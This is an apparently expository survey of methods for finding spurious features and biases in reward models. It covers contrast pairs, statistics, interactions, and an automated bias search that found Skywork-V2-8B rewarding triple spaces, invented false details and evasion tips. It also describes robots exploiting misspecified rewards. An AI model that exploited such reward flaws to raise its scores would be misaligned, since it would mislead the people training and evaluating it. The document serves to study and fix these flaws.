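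The wording of the instruction can also matter. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses five prompt variants for each kind of rewrite and randomly assigns one to each text. This makes the result less dependent on a single wording without adding rewrites. Different rewriters and prompts can still introduce the same unintended changes, so people should check some of the pairs.

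### What human raters can and cannot settle

Raters should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which one is edited. They can first say which version has more of the attribute and what else differs, and then which they prefer. Asking for the preference first might lead them to look for differences that justify it. The first two answers show whether the edit changed only the intended attribute, and the preference shows whether a sound reward model should score the versions differently.

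People disagree too. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between their raters. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.55 means the raters often agreed, but a single rater's answer is still a poor way to judge whether a particular edit worked.

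Kappa is especially useful when flaws are rare. In the claim-verification study, annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 pairs as flawed, but never the same ones. They agree on 90 pairs, but they would be expected to agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Their estimate that about 5 per cent of the pairs are flawed might be reasonable, but removing the pairs that either of them marked would not reliably remove the flawed ones.

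A small human check also cannot rule out rare errors. If raters find no flaws in 100 randomly chosen pairs, about 3 per cent of all pairs could still be flawed, or about 6 per cent if the raters checked only 50.

### Looking for changes inside the reward model

All these checks depend on someone noticing or measuring a change in the text. A tester with access to the reward model's internal state can also look for changes there, for example with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents the internal state as a combination of a few active features from a list of thousands. Some of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as web addresses, repeated text or an apology.

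The tester runs the reward model on both versions and lists the features whose activity changed. The tester can then estimate how much one of those features contributed to the score by switching it off and scoring the text again. Suppose an edit meant to shorten a response cuts it off before the final full stop, and a feature for sentence-ending punctuation is no longer active. If that feature accounts for most of the drop in score, the missing full stop may matter more than the length.

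This check focuses on changes that affect the score, including some that a human reader would miss. But people have to work out what each feature represents, often from the texts that activate it most strongly, and one property may be spread over several features. In experiments on a preference model with about seven billion parameters, switching off the features for a suspected cause often removed only part of the difference in score. An unexpected active feature is a good reason to inspect a pair, but the edit may have made unintended changes even if no such feature appears.

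### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the pairs pass every check, and a reward model prefers the version with more jargon in 60 of 100 independent pairs. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or about 50 to 70 per cent. The model might be almost indifferent to jargon or have a clear preference for it. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs, so 400 pairs with the same result would give about 55 to 65 per cent.

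The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten edits of the same response share its topic, mistakes and style. If results for edits of the same response have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 pairs made from ten responses give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27, independent pairs. The interval around 60 per cent then widens to about 42 to 78 per cent.

He and colleagues' data had a similar structure, with three proposed explanations for each of 300 response pairs. They compared their method with GPT-4o using a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole response pairs, keeping each pair's explanations together, and recalculates the difference between the methods. In one training run, their method's explanations passed tests in both directions 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 9.4). That interval reflects uncertainty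 from the choice of response pairs, but it would not reveal a systematic fault in the rewriter.

Testing many attributes also increases the risk of false findings. If none of the 15 attributes in a test affects a reward model's scores, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests reduces this risk, but makes real, modest effects easier to miss. With 100 pairs per attribute, the model would have to score one version higher in about 65 pairs instead of about 60. A tester can instead use the first set of pairs to choose promising attributes and test only those on new pairs.

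The new pairs need to be separate from any used to choose the edits. Shin and Sala considered between 12 and 53 kinds of edit for each dataset and kept the two to six that most improved results on validation data. They averaged those results over five random splits of the dataset, so items used to choose the edits in one split were probably test items in another. The reported gains may therefore be somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

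Judges that compare two responses need a further precaution, because their verdicts may depend on the order of the responses. If a judge picks the first response in 70 per cent of evenly matched pairs, an edited version that always comes first will appear to win 70 per cent of the time. He and colleagues randomise the order for such judges, which prevents this bias from favouring one side on average. Running every pair in both orders also shows which verdicts depend on position. If the judge picks the first response both times, the pair should count as undecided, not as half a win for each version. Reward models that score each response separately avoid this problem, but the judges used to check their contrast pairs often have it.

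## Does changing one feature reveal the boundary when features vary together?

If every edit in a test changes only one attribute, the results describe each attribute separately, but real responses differ in many attributes at once. Longer answers usually contain more facts, and politer ones often hedge more. How much this matters depends on why the attributes vary together.

| Why the features vary together | Example | What a tester can do |
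|---|---|---|
| They are correlated in the test responses | The negative reviews in a collection have more typos | Edit one feature and leave the other alone |
| They were correlated in the training data | The correct response was nearly always the longer one | Score pairs that break the correlation |
| Some combinations cannot exist | Nobody can state twenty facts in ten words | Ask only about combinations that can exist |
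| The effect of one depends on the other | Extra length helps wrong answers and hurts correct ones | Change both features together |

### Correlations in the test responses

When features are correlated only in the test responses, as sentiment and typos were in the film reviews, an edit that changes only one of them is enough. But some edits change both. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges that making an answer clearer may also change its length. It addresses this in training by attaching the same two answers to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. A tester could also swap the question. Suppose the clearer version of an answer about tax scores 0.9 points higher than the original and is 40 words longer. If it still scores 0.6 points higher when both answers follow a question about volcanoes, length or style probably explains much of the original difference. The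 0.6 is only a rough guide, because a reward model may treat length differently in irrelevant answers.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) separates length from content with two kinds of response pairs. In the first, the content stays the same while the length changes through filler, repeated sentences, paraphrase or a new format, and a classifier checks that the meaning is unchanged. In the second, the facts or level of detail change while the length stays within one of five bands, from very short to very long. The paper treats responses in the same band as equally long.

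To diagnose length bias in a comparison, Kim and colleagues replace one response at a time with versions of a different length and count how often the preference flips. With four versions of each response, there are eight new comparisons, and five flips would be enough to mark the original preference as length-biased. As with the flip rate, close comparisons are more likely to be marked than those with wide margins. Some of the edits also change more than length, since adding filler makes a text worse to read and reformatting changes another attribute. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between responses of about the same length reflects the quality of the content. Tone could also explain such a preference, and they list it among the factors that future versions of the method should include.

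### Correlations in the training data

Even if each test pair changes only one feature, the reward model learned from data in which the features varied together. If its score is again a × correctness + b × length, and the winner of every training pair had one more unit of each than the loser, then every training margin is a + b. The table shows three models that fit the training data equally well.

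| Weights (a, b) | Margin on every training pair | Margin of a short correct answer over a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |

More comparisons of the same kind would not separate these models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data however large the sample, so a spurious feature can look just like one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin, and nobody can tell the difference until the coin is somewhere else.

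Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this can do. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, and generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check what the models had learned. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

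| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, trained on the true reward | Success rate, trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples had the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. The two match while the spoon is in front. Once the spoon is behind the head, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further away, so the robot carried the food past the patient. The learned reward gave this robot an average of 277 and a competent one 124, while the true rewards were −27 and 129. The robot had learned to do what the reward model rewarded,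 so the fault was in the reward model.

One test comparison with the spoon behind the patient's head could have exposed the problem. The corresponding test for a language reward model compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Such pairs can show what one network learned, but not whether another network trained on the same data would learn the same thing. All three models in the table of weights fit the data perfectly, and which one training produces may depend on the starting network or on chance. Testers should therefore repeat these tests for every new reward model, even when the training data have not changed.

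Correlated labels may also be only part of the cause. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes an early attempt to remove length bias by balancing the training pairs so that, at each length difference, the longer response was preferred about as often as the shorter one. On the Stack dataset, this weakened the link between length and score, and the reward model still predicted preferences better than chance. The length bias remained on RLCD, another dataset.

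### Combinations that cannot exist

A tester can break a correlation only if the missing combinations are possible. Statisticians call this condition overlap. For a yes-or-no attribute A and other features Z, it requires

0 < P(A = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every value z

In words, whatever the other features are, a response could either have the attribute or lack it.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why text seems to break this rule automatically. They ask how a polite tone affects an email's reply time. The topic or the writing level could affect both, and nobody can list every such feature in advance. The text determines the tone, so the probability that a given text is polite is always 0 or 1. This rules out comparing emails with identical text, which would seem to be the safest comparison, because no two identical emails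 differ in politeness.

They call this violation apparent because emails can be compared without using their whole text. Their method trains a network to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and then compares emails with similar pairs of predictions. These predictions retain what the text implies about the reply time and drop the wording that reveals only the tone. If the tone can still be guessed almost perfectly from the predictions, the overlap violation is real and the method cannot fix it. Someone testing a reward model can usually edit a response instead of searching for a match, but editing does not fix a real violation either.

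Informativeness and length, for example, cannot always be changed separately. Suppose stating a fact takes at least five words, so twenty facts need at least 100. A tester can keep the twenty facts and compare 100 words with 200, or keep the length at 200 words and compare five facts with twenty. But no response can state twenty facts in 50 words, so the effect of going from 50 words to 200 with twenty facts is undefined, and more data or a better rewriter would not help. A rewriter asked to fit twenty facts into 50 words has to drop facts or exceed the limit, and a careless tester would record the result as an effect of length.

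The tester therefore has to choose between measuring the effect of padding and measuring the effect of length as good writers use it, usually to add facts. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to divide a judge's view of quality along these lines:

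quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. It was measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is given the question.

Their judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which had also written the ordinary responses. Repeating an ordinary response three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50 per cent. The win rate rose when they asked for more detail and fell when they asked for concise answers. This suggests that this judge, at least, rewarded information more than length. However, the division is less clean than the formula implies. Entropy counts irrelevant as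 well as relevant information, so long answers full of unrelated details had to count as low in desirability. Asking for more detail may also have changed the tone or organisation.

The formula also adds the two parts together, which assumes that neither changes the effect of the other. Hu and colleagues varied one part while trying to keep the other constant, which cannot test that assumption. They also limit their claim about information to responses without problems such as bias or toxic language. If extra information helps good responses but not bad ones, its effect depends on desirability, and the assumption is false.

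### When the effect of one feature depends on another

Such a dependence is called an interaction. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers to the same question:

| | Concise | Verbose | Effect of verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.3 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Effect of correctness | +0.7 | −0.5 | |

A tester who starts from the wrong concise answer and makes one change at a time finds that correctness adds 0.7 points and verbosity adds 0.3. Adding these effects predicts a score of 2.3 for a correct verbose answer. The actual score is 1.1. The interaction is the size of this error:

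interaction = 1.1 − 2.0 − 1.6 + 1.3 = −1.2

The error also puts the comparison on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Based on the single edits, the correct verbose answer should score 1.0 higher than the wrong concise one, a preference probability of about 73 per cent. It actually scores 0.2 lower, a probability of about 45 per cent. Both edits were clean and both measurements were right, but the reward model still prefers the wrong concise answer to one that is correct and whose verbosity was supposed to raise its score.

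A tester who starts from the correct concise answer instead finds that verbosity lowers the reward by 0.9 points. The two testers would report opposite effects of verbosity for the same reward model and question.

Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement. If a share p of the answers in a test set are verbose, the average effect of correctness is 0.7 − 1.2p, which is +0.1 when half the answers are verbose and zero when about 58 per cent are. At that point, a report that correctness has no average effect would be accurate, but would hide that the model rewards correctness in concise answers and penalises it in verbose ones.

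The interaction also changes the shape of the boundary. Against a rival answer that scores 1.5, the correct concise answer and the wrong verbose answer win, while the wrong concise answer and the correct verbose answer lose. No weighted sum of correctness and verbosity can produce this pattern, because correctness would raise the scores of concise and verbose answers by the same amount. The correct verbose answer would then score higher than the wrong verbose answer, so it would win too.

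Several methods assume no such interaction. RATE, for example, assumes that the score is additive in the features a rewriter changes by accident. *CoLD* (2025) corrects for length in process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. It estimates the effect of a step's length while holding correctness at a reference value, then subtracts that effect from the score. If the reference in the example above were a wrong answer, the correction would subtract 0.3 points from every verbose answer. The correct verbose answer would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, although its length had already lowered its score by 0.9 points.

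### Crossing several features

The direct way to find interactions is to score every combination of the attributes, which is called a factorial design. The four answers above form the smallest one. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of versions. Scoring only the original, each edit alone and each pair of edits requires fewer versions and is enough to measure interactions between two attributes at one starting point.

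| Yes-or-no attributes | Original and single edits | With every pair of edits added | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 16 | 121 | 32,768 |

At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, generating all 32,768 versions of one response would cost about $40, and doing so for 500 responses would cost about $20,000. Quality is a bigger obstacle than price. If a rewriter gets each of the 15 attributes right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 46 per cent of the versions would have all of them right. Chang and colleagues also found that rewriters make larger errors when a request goes against the usual correlations between attributes, and a full factorial design includes many such requests.

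Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect also takes four times as many responses, assuming independent errors. Each average effect compares half of the responses with the other half, while an interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on fewer responses.

A fractional factorial design saves work by scoring only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Suppose a tester adds hedging as a third attribute and makes only four of the eight possible versions. The correct verbose and wrong concise answers are hedged, and the other two are not. If hedging has no effect on the score, the hedged answers average (1.1 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.2 and the others average (2.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.8. Hedging then appears to lower the score by 0.6 points, but this difference comes entirely from the interaction between correctness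 and verbosity.

Larger fractions can avoid that mistake. With five attributes, a suitable half of the 32 versions is enough to estimate each attribute's effect and each two-way interaction separately, provided that interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. Sixteen versions can also measure the average effects of 15 attributes, the same number of texts that single edits require. Each estimate then uses all 16 scores instead of two, which reduces the variance from random error to an eighth of that with single edits, but each estimate also includes several interactions. This design is worthwhile only if the tester has good reason to believe that the interactions are small.

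Another option is to give each response a random combination of attributes, as survey researchers do when they ask people to choose between invented job candidates or products. With 2,000 responses and 15 attributes, about 1,000 would have any given attribute, and about 500 would fall into each of the four combinations of any two. The tester can then estimate every average effect and every two-way interaction from the same set. However, the tester has to leave out impossible combinations, which makes the attributes correlated again. If no short response has many facts, the longer responses will contain more facts on average, and the tester has to adjust for that in the analysis. The average effects also still depend on the chosen mix of attributes, as the example with verbose answers showed.

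Changing one feature at a time is easier when the features belong to the judge rather than the response. A program can set the judge's features exactly and combine them freely, so accidental changes and overlap between features cause little trouble. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs that vary in the prompt, rating scale, model and other settings, and averages the effect of each choice over pairs of designs. Accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent, but two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5 per cent of the ambiguous items.

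*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on all four combinations of correctness and hedging, but only three of correctness and verbosity, leaving out the verbose wrong answer. Three combinations can show that a concise wrong answer scores higher than a verbose correct one, but not whether correctness and verbosity interact. Without the score of 1.6 in the example above, we could not rule out a value of 0.4, which would mean that verbosity lowers the score by 0.9 points whether or not the answer is correct.

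### Interactions that people would want

An interaction between features may reflect what people want rather than a fault in the reward model. People may want hedging in an answer that is likely to be wrong but find it annoying in one that is certainly right. A refusal may be the best response to a dangerous request but useless for a harmless one. A reward model in which hedging or refusing had the same effect on the score in every context would not capture these preferences.

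Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction for text classifiers. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- **Necessity** is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature were different, given an example that has both the feature and the label.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, given an example that has neither.

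The name of a film's director is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for one sentence to contradict another, since removing it removes the contradiction, but it is not sufficient, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers had called both kinds of feature spurious. Joshi and colleagues argue that a classifier should depend on the second kind and makes a mistake only if it ignores the context.

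If people prefer an answer regardless of its number of exclamation marks, a reward model should keep its preference when a tester removes them. But if the preference flips when the tester removes a hedge, the flip could be correct, depending on whether the answer was uncertain. To find out whether the model rewards hedging regardless of uncertainty, the tester has to keep the hedge and change the rest of the answer.

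Changing the context introduces other problems. Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. They used two sets of high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned for the task, was right on 93.6 per cent of the pairs from the task's usual data but only 56.2 per cent of those from HANS, a set built to challenge such models. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 82.5 and 12.9 per cent. The HANS pairs also required understanding grammar that was rare in the usual data, such as certain passive constructions, so the low scores may partly reflect that difficulty.

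A crossed test of a reward model could go wrong in the same way. To write a verbose wrong answer, a rewriter has to choose an error and elaborate on it. One rewriter might add an arithmetic slip in the last line, and another might base the whole explanation on a false premise. The reward model may penalize the false premise but not the slip, so the two tests could measure different interactions between correctness and verbosity. Using several kinds of error and reporting their results separately would show how much the interaction depends on the choice of error.

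### The case for one feature at a time

Single edits are still useful when features may interact. If an edit changes only one attribute, that attribute caused the change in score for that response, however the reward model combines features. A pair that differs in one respect is also much easier for a reader to check than a set of 32 versions.

Single edits can also be accurate for small changes. Suppose the four scores in the example are the corners of a smooth surface:

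score = 1.3 + 0.7c + 0.3v − 1.2cv

Here c measures how far the answer has moved from wrong to correct, and v measures how far it has moved from concise to verbose, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The interaction is proportional to the product of the two changes, so it is tiny when both are small.

| Share of both changes made | Prediction from single effects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | 1.39 |
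| 50% | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.10 |

The interaction matters little for finding small edits that would improve a particular answer, but it matters for finding which of two very different answers the model scores higher. The score returns to its starting value when the two changes are about 83 per cent complete, and no single edit to the original answer reveals this. Real scores may also be less smooth than this formula, because a single word can reverse an answer's meaning.

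The main argument against relying on single edits is that each set of them shows only how the score changes from one starting response. The same attribute can have no effect on one response and a large effect on another. For example, citing sources raised the score only of medical answers.

A sensible compromise is to make single edits to many different starting responses and check whether the effects vary with the responses' other features. If verbosity raises the reward for wrong answers and lowers it for correct ones, the correctness of the original response will predict the effect of making it more verbose. The tester can then test combinations of only the attributes whose effects vary most. This takes fewer examples than testing every combination, and the starting responses can come from real data. It can still miss an interaction with a feature that the tester did not measure or that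 hardly varies among the starting responses.

### Do unnatural responses matter?

Edits that change only one feature can produce responses that hardly anyone would write. Kim and colleagues describe ordinary responses as lying on a surface within the space of all combinations of content and length. An edit that stays on this surface changes both, just as changing the hairstyle in a portrait may also change the person's apparent gender. Changing length alone means leaving the surface, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

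Testers therefore face a trade-off between natural edits, which also change correlated features, and cleaner edits, which may produce responses the model will never have to score. For example, a strange result for a 600-word answer that repeats one fact twenty times may not matter in practice if nobody ever submits such an answer.

But training can make rare responses common. In the usual form of RLHF, the best language model for a reward r satisfies

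π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the language model before training and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose one kind of response has a probability of 1 in 100,000 before training and scores 1 point higher than everything else. With β at 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it would make up about 18 per cent of responses. With β at 0.05, it would make up nearly all of them. Actual training only approximates this formula, and it cannot reinforce a response that the language model never writes.

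Picking the best of several responses exerts less pressure. A kind of response that occurs once in 1,000 responses would appear in only about 1.6 per cent of sets of 16, but in about 63 per cent of sets of 1,000.

Optimisation can lead far from the behaviour a reward model ranks correctly, as Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show. The reward model for the reaching task correctly ranked a robot that only folded its arm below one that reached the target. But it gave very high rewards to a robot that folded its arm and spun rapidly, and training produced that behaviour. However, the robots could try any movement, whereas the penalty in RLHF keeps a language model closer to ordinary text.

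Lamparth and colleagues provide more direct evidence about language models. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs for each setting. The penalty made responses shorter and more confident in tone, but less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed noticeably. The experiment covers only one small language model and one reward model, but it shows that changing the reward for one feature can move training towards a different combination of features.

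Whether an unnatural response matters therefore depends on its score and on how likely the language model is to produce it during training. If an odd combination of features scores above good answers, training may make it more common, even if it is rare at first. A combination that scores poorly will usually become rarer. This is harmless if the response is bad, but harmful if it is sometimes what the user needs, like the correct verbose answer in the example. To find the combinations that matter, a tester can train a language model on the reward model for a while, collect its responses, and edit them to make contrast pairs. These pairs test the boundary near the kinds of responses that the reward model leads the language model to produce.

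## How can contrasts find features that nobody thought to test?

Someone has to propose an attribute before an edit can test it. Jiang and colleagues' 15 attributes include clarity and verbosity but not the spacing between words, so their method could not have shown that a reward model favours extra spaces. If every edit on a list leaves a preference unchanged, the list may be missing the reason for that preference. Broad attributes can also hide a specific cause, because asking for a "more helpful" response can change several things at once.

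Pathmanathan and Huang's REFORM finds failures without a list of features to test, but someone still has to work out what those failures have in common. Other methods use a language model to describe possible features, then check them with contrasts.

### A search that refines its own guesses

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for attributes that a reward model favours but people would not want. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people as the judge. Two numbers describe each attribute A:

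- R(A) is the average change in score when a response has A rather than lacking it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, with a tie counting as half.

A is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half.

They search 20 topics separately, because a reward model may favour a feature in only one kind of conversation. For example, list formatting changed one model's score by only 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. For each topic, the search has five steps:

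1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. Its instructions do not mention reward models, so that it does not simply repeat known biases. The researchers also reverse the scores, so that features the reward model favours look like features of bad answers.
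3. A language model merges proposals that mean the same thing, leaving up to 64 candidates.
4. GPT-5 mini adds each candidate feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
5. The 16 most promising candidates survive, a language model writes four variations of each, and testing starts again on new prompts. After five rounds of testing, ten candidates remain.

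A candidate is more promising if it raises the score more or if the judge objects to it more strongly, and one candidate may lead on the first measure while another leads on the second. The search therefore favours candidates near the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The table shows how this led to one of the paper's strangest results.

| Round | Candidate feature | Average change in score | Judge prefers the version with it |
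|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of candidates began with a single typo in one of the original answers. The reward model gave lower scores to typos and doubled words, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped the idea in the first round. The idea probably survived because the judge almost never preferred the versions with these errors. Of the last two candidates, extra spacing raises the score more, but the judge rejects triple spaces more often, so neither is better on both measures.

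### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test set at the time. They tested the surviving candidates on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They then removed duplicates and kept only the candidates that looked undesirable to them, which left 17 from seven of the 20 topics. To pass a final test on unseen prompts, a candidate had to show a significant effect on the reward model with at least two of the three rewriters, and a significant effect on the judge with at least two. Ten candidates passed. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result among the rewriters.

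| Topic | Added feature | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
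| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
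| Unethical requests | A description of mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Triple spaces are the clearest error. They add no information, and the judge preferred them in only 2 per cent of pairs. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.2 points implies that about 77 per cent of people would prefer the version with triple spaces.

The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the average score in 13 of the 20 topics, by as much as 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, and lowered it in the other seven, by as much as 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average change across all 20 topics was only about +0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics equally could have tested triple spaces and found almost no effect.

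The quotation bias turned out to be part of a more serious problem. In this topic, users ask about events that never happened, and the rewriter might add an invented denial from a company or editor. The search had found only the narrow bias towards quotations, but Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for made-up detail. To test this, they wrote their own attribute, which called for specific false details about the event that are not obviously wrong. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the result in only 16 per cent of pairs.

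Four of the seven candidates that failed had no reliable effect on the reward model, and in all four the largest effect came from GPT-5 mini, the only rewriter used in the search. For example, long, multi-sentence bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two rewriters did. The search seems to have selected partly for GPT-5 mini's way of adding a feature. The same feature added to the same response can change the score by different amounts depending on the rewriter, since the score changes for any two rewriters had a correlation of only about 0.5.

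Three other candidates failed only because the judge did not clearly disfavor them. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points, but the judge favored answers with and without the phrase equally. This is not a bias under the paper's definition, although a developer would call a phrase that adds points without improving the answer a spurious feature. The search looks for preferences that make answers worse, so it can discard preferences for irrelevant features.

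### Could something else explain the higher scores?

For most attributes, Wang and colleagues compare a rewrite with the original, whereas RATE compares two rewrites, so general improvements by the rewriter could inflate their results. They tell the rewriter not to correct mistakes, however, and adding emojis lowered the score by 2.20 points on average, so general improvements are unlikely to explain the whole list.

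Length is a more plausible problem. The rewriter is supposed to keep a response's length about the same, but it can hardly do that when the original is "I can't fulfill that request." One rewrite adds a sentence of more than 20 words about how people get caught sneaking into concerts. The paper prints nine randomly chosen pairs for the unsourced quotation, the mental health advice and the mistakes that get people caught, and in eight of them the original is a short refusal or says that the model cannot verify something. Skywork-V2-8B may reward almost any change that makes such answers less abrupt. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the same refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the feature itself.

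The evidence that all ten features are undesirable is also weaker than the evidence that they raise the score. It comes from one language model and the researchers' own reading, without a separate panel of raters. Few people would want triple spaces, but some might welcome a checklist for reporting unethical behaviour.

### Several rounds or many guesses at once

Repeated refinement takes time, so it should find more than a flat search to be worth using. A flat search, often called best-of-N, proposes many candidates at once and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared three versions, each with 320 candidates per topic. One ran for five rounds with four variations of each survivor, another ran for three rounds with eight variations, and the flat search tested all its candidates in one round.

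To compare the results, they add up the biases' strengths but give less credit for near-duplicates:

total = Σ R(Aᵢ) × (1 − similarity of Aᵢ to its closest match among the stronger biases)

If a search finds two biases with strengths of 3 and 2 and a similarity of 0.9, the total is 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 3.2. With a similarity of 0.2, it would be 4.6. The similarities come from a language model's embeddings of the bias descriptions.

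Only six topics produced biases that passed validation. Across these, the five-round search did best overall and the flat search worst, but the researchers ran each version only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The five-round search's advantage may also come only partly from better ideas, because a candidate that survives several rounds has to succeed on new prompts each time, while one in the flat search can pass by luck on a single batch of 32 prompts.

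### Planting biases to see what the search misses

Contrast tests can remove false candidates, but they cannot reveal how many real biases nobody proposed. Measuring this share, called recall, requires a list of the biases that are really there, and no such list exists for an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore planted some. They took a reward model and changed its scores whenever a simple program found a chosen attribute:

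score in the reward model's role = r + b × A + noise

score in the judge's role = r − b × A + noise

Here r is the original score, A is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the planted bias. The random noise represents all the other features that affect scores. The attributes were an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists.

They tested only the step in which a language model proposes candidates. The model often proposed the affirmative opening even when the noise was much larger than the bias, which suggests that its proposals depend only partly on the scores. It might suggest such an opening simply because some answers have one and others do not. Bad guesses mainly waste tests, since later tests can discard them. However, success with such a familiar feature is weak evidence that the model would propose unusual ones.

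Recall depended much more on how common the attribute was. It was highest when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. The researchers made only ten attempts under each condition, so eight successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 94 per cent.

None of the sampled answers on political opinions had triple spaces, so the proposal step could not have found them there. The search found them only by varying an idea about typos. The existing test of recall leaves out the part of the search that found this most surprising result. A stronger test would plant a rare and peculiar bias and run the whole search. Wang and colleagues conclude they have probably not missed any obvious and widespread biases. Their evidence supports this for features that appear in many sampled answers and are easy to name, but not for rare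 ones.

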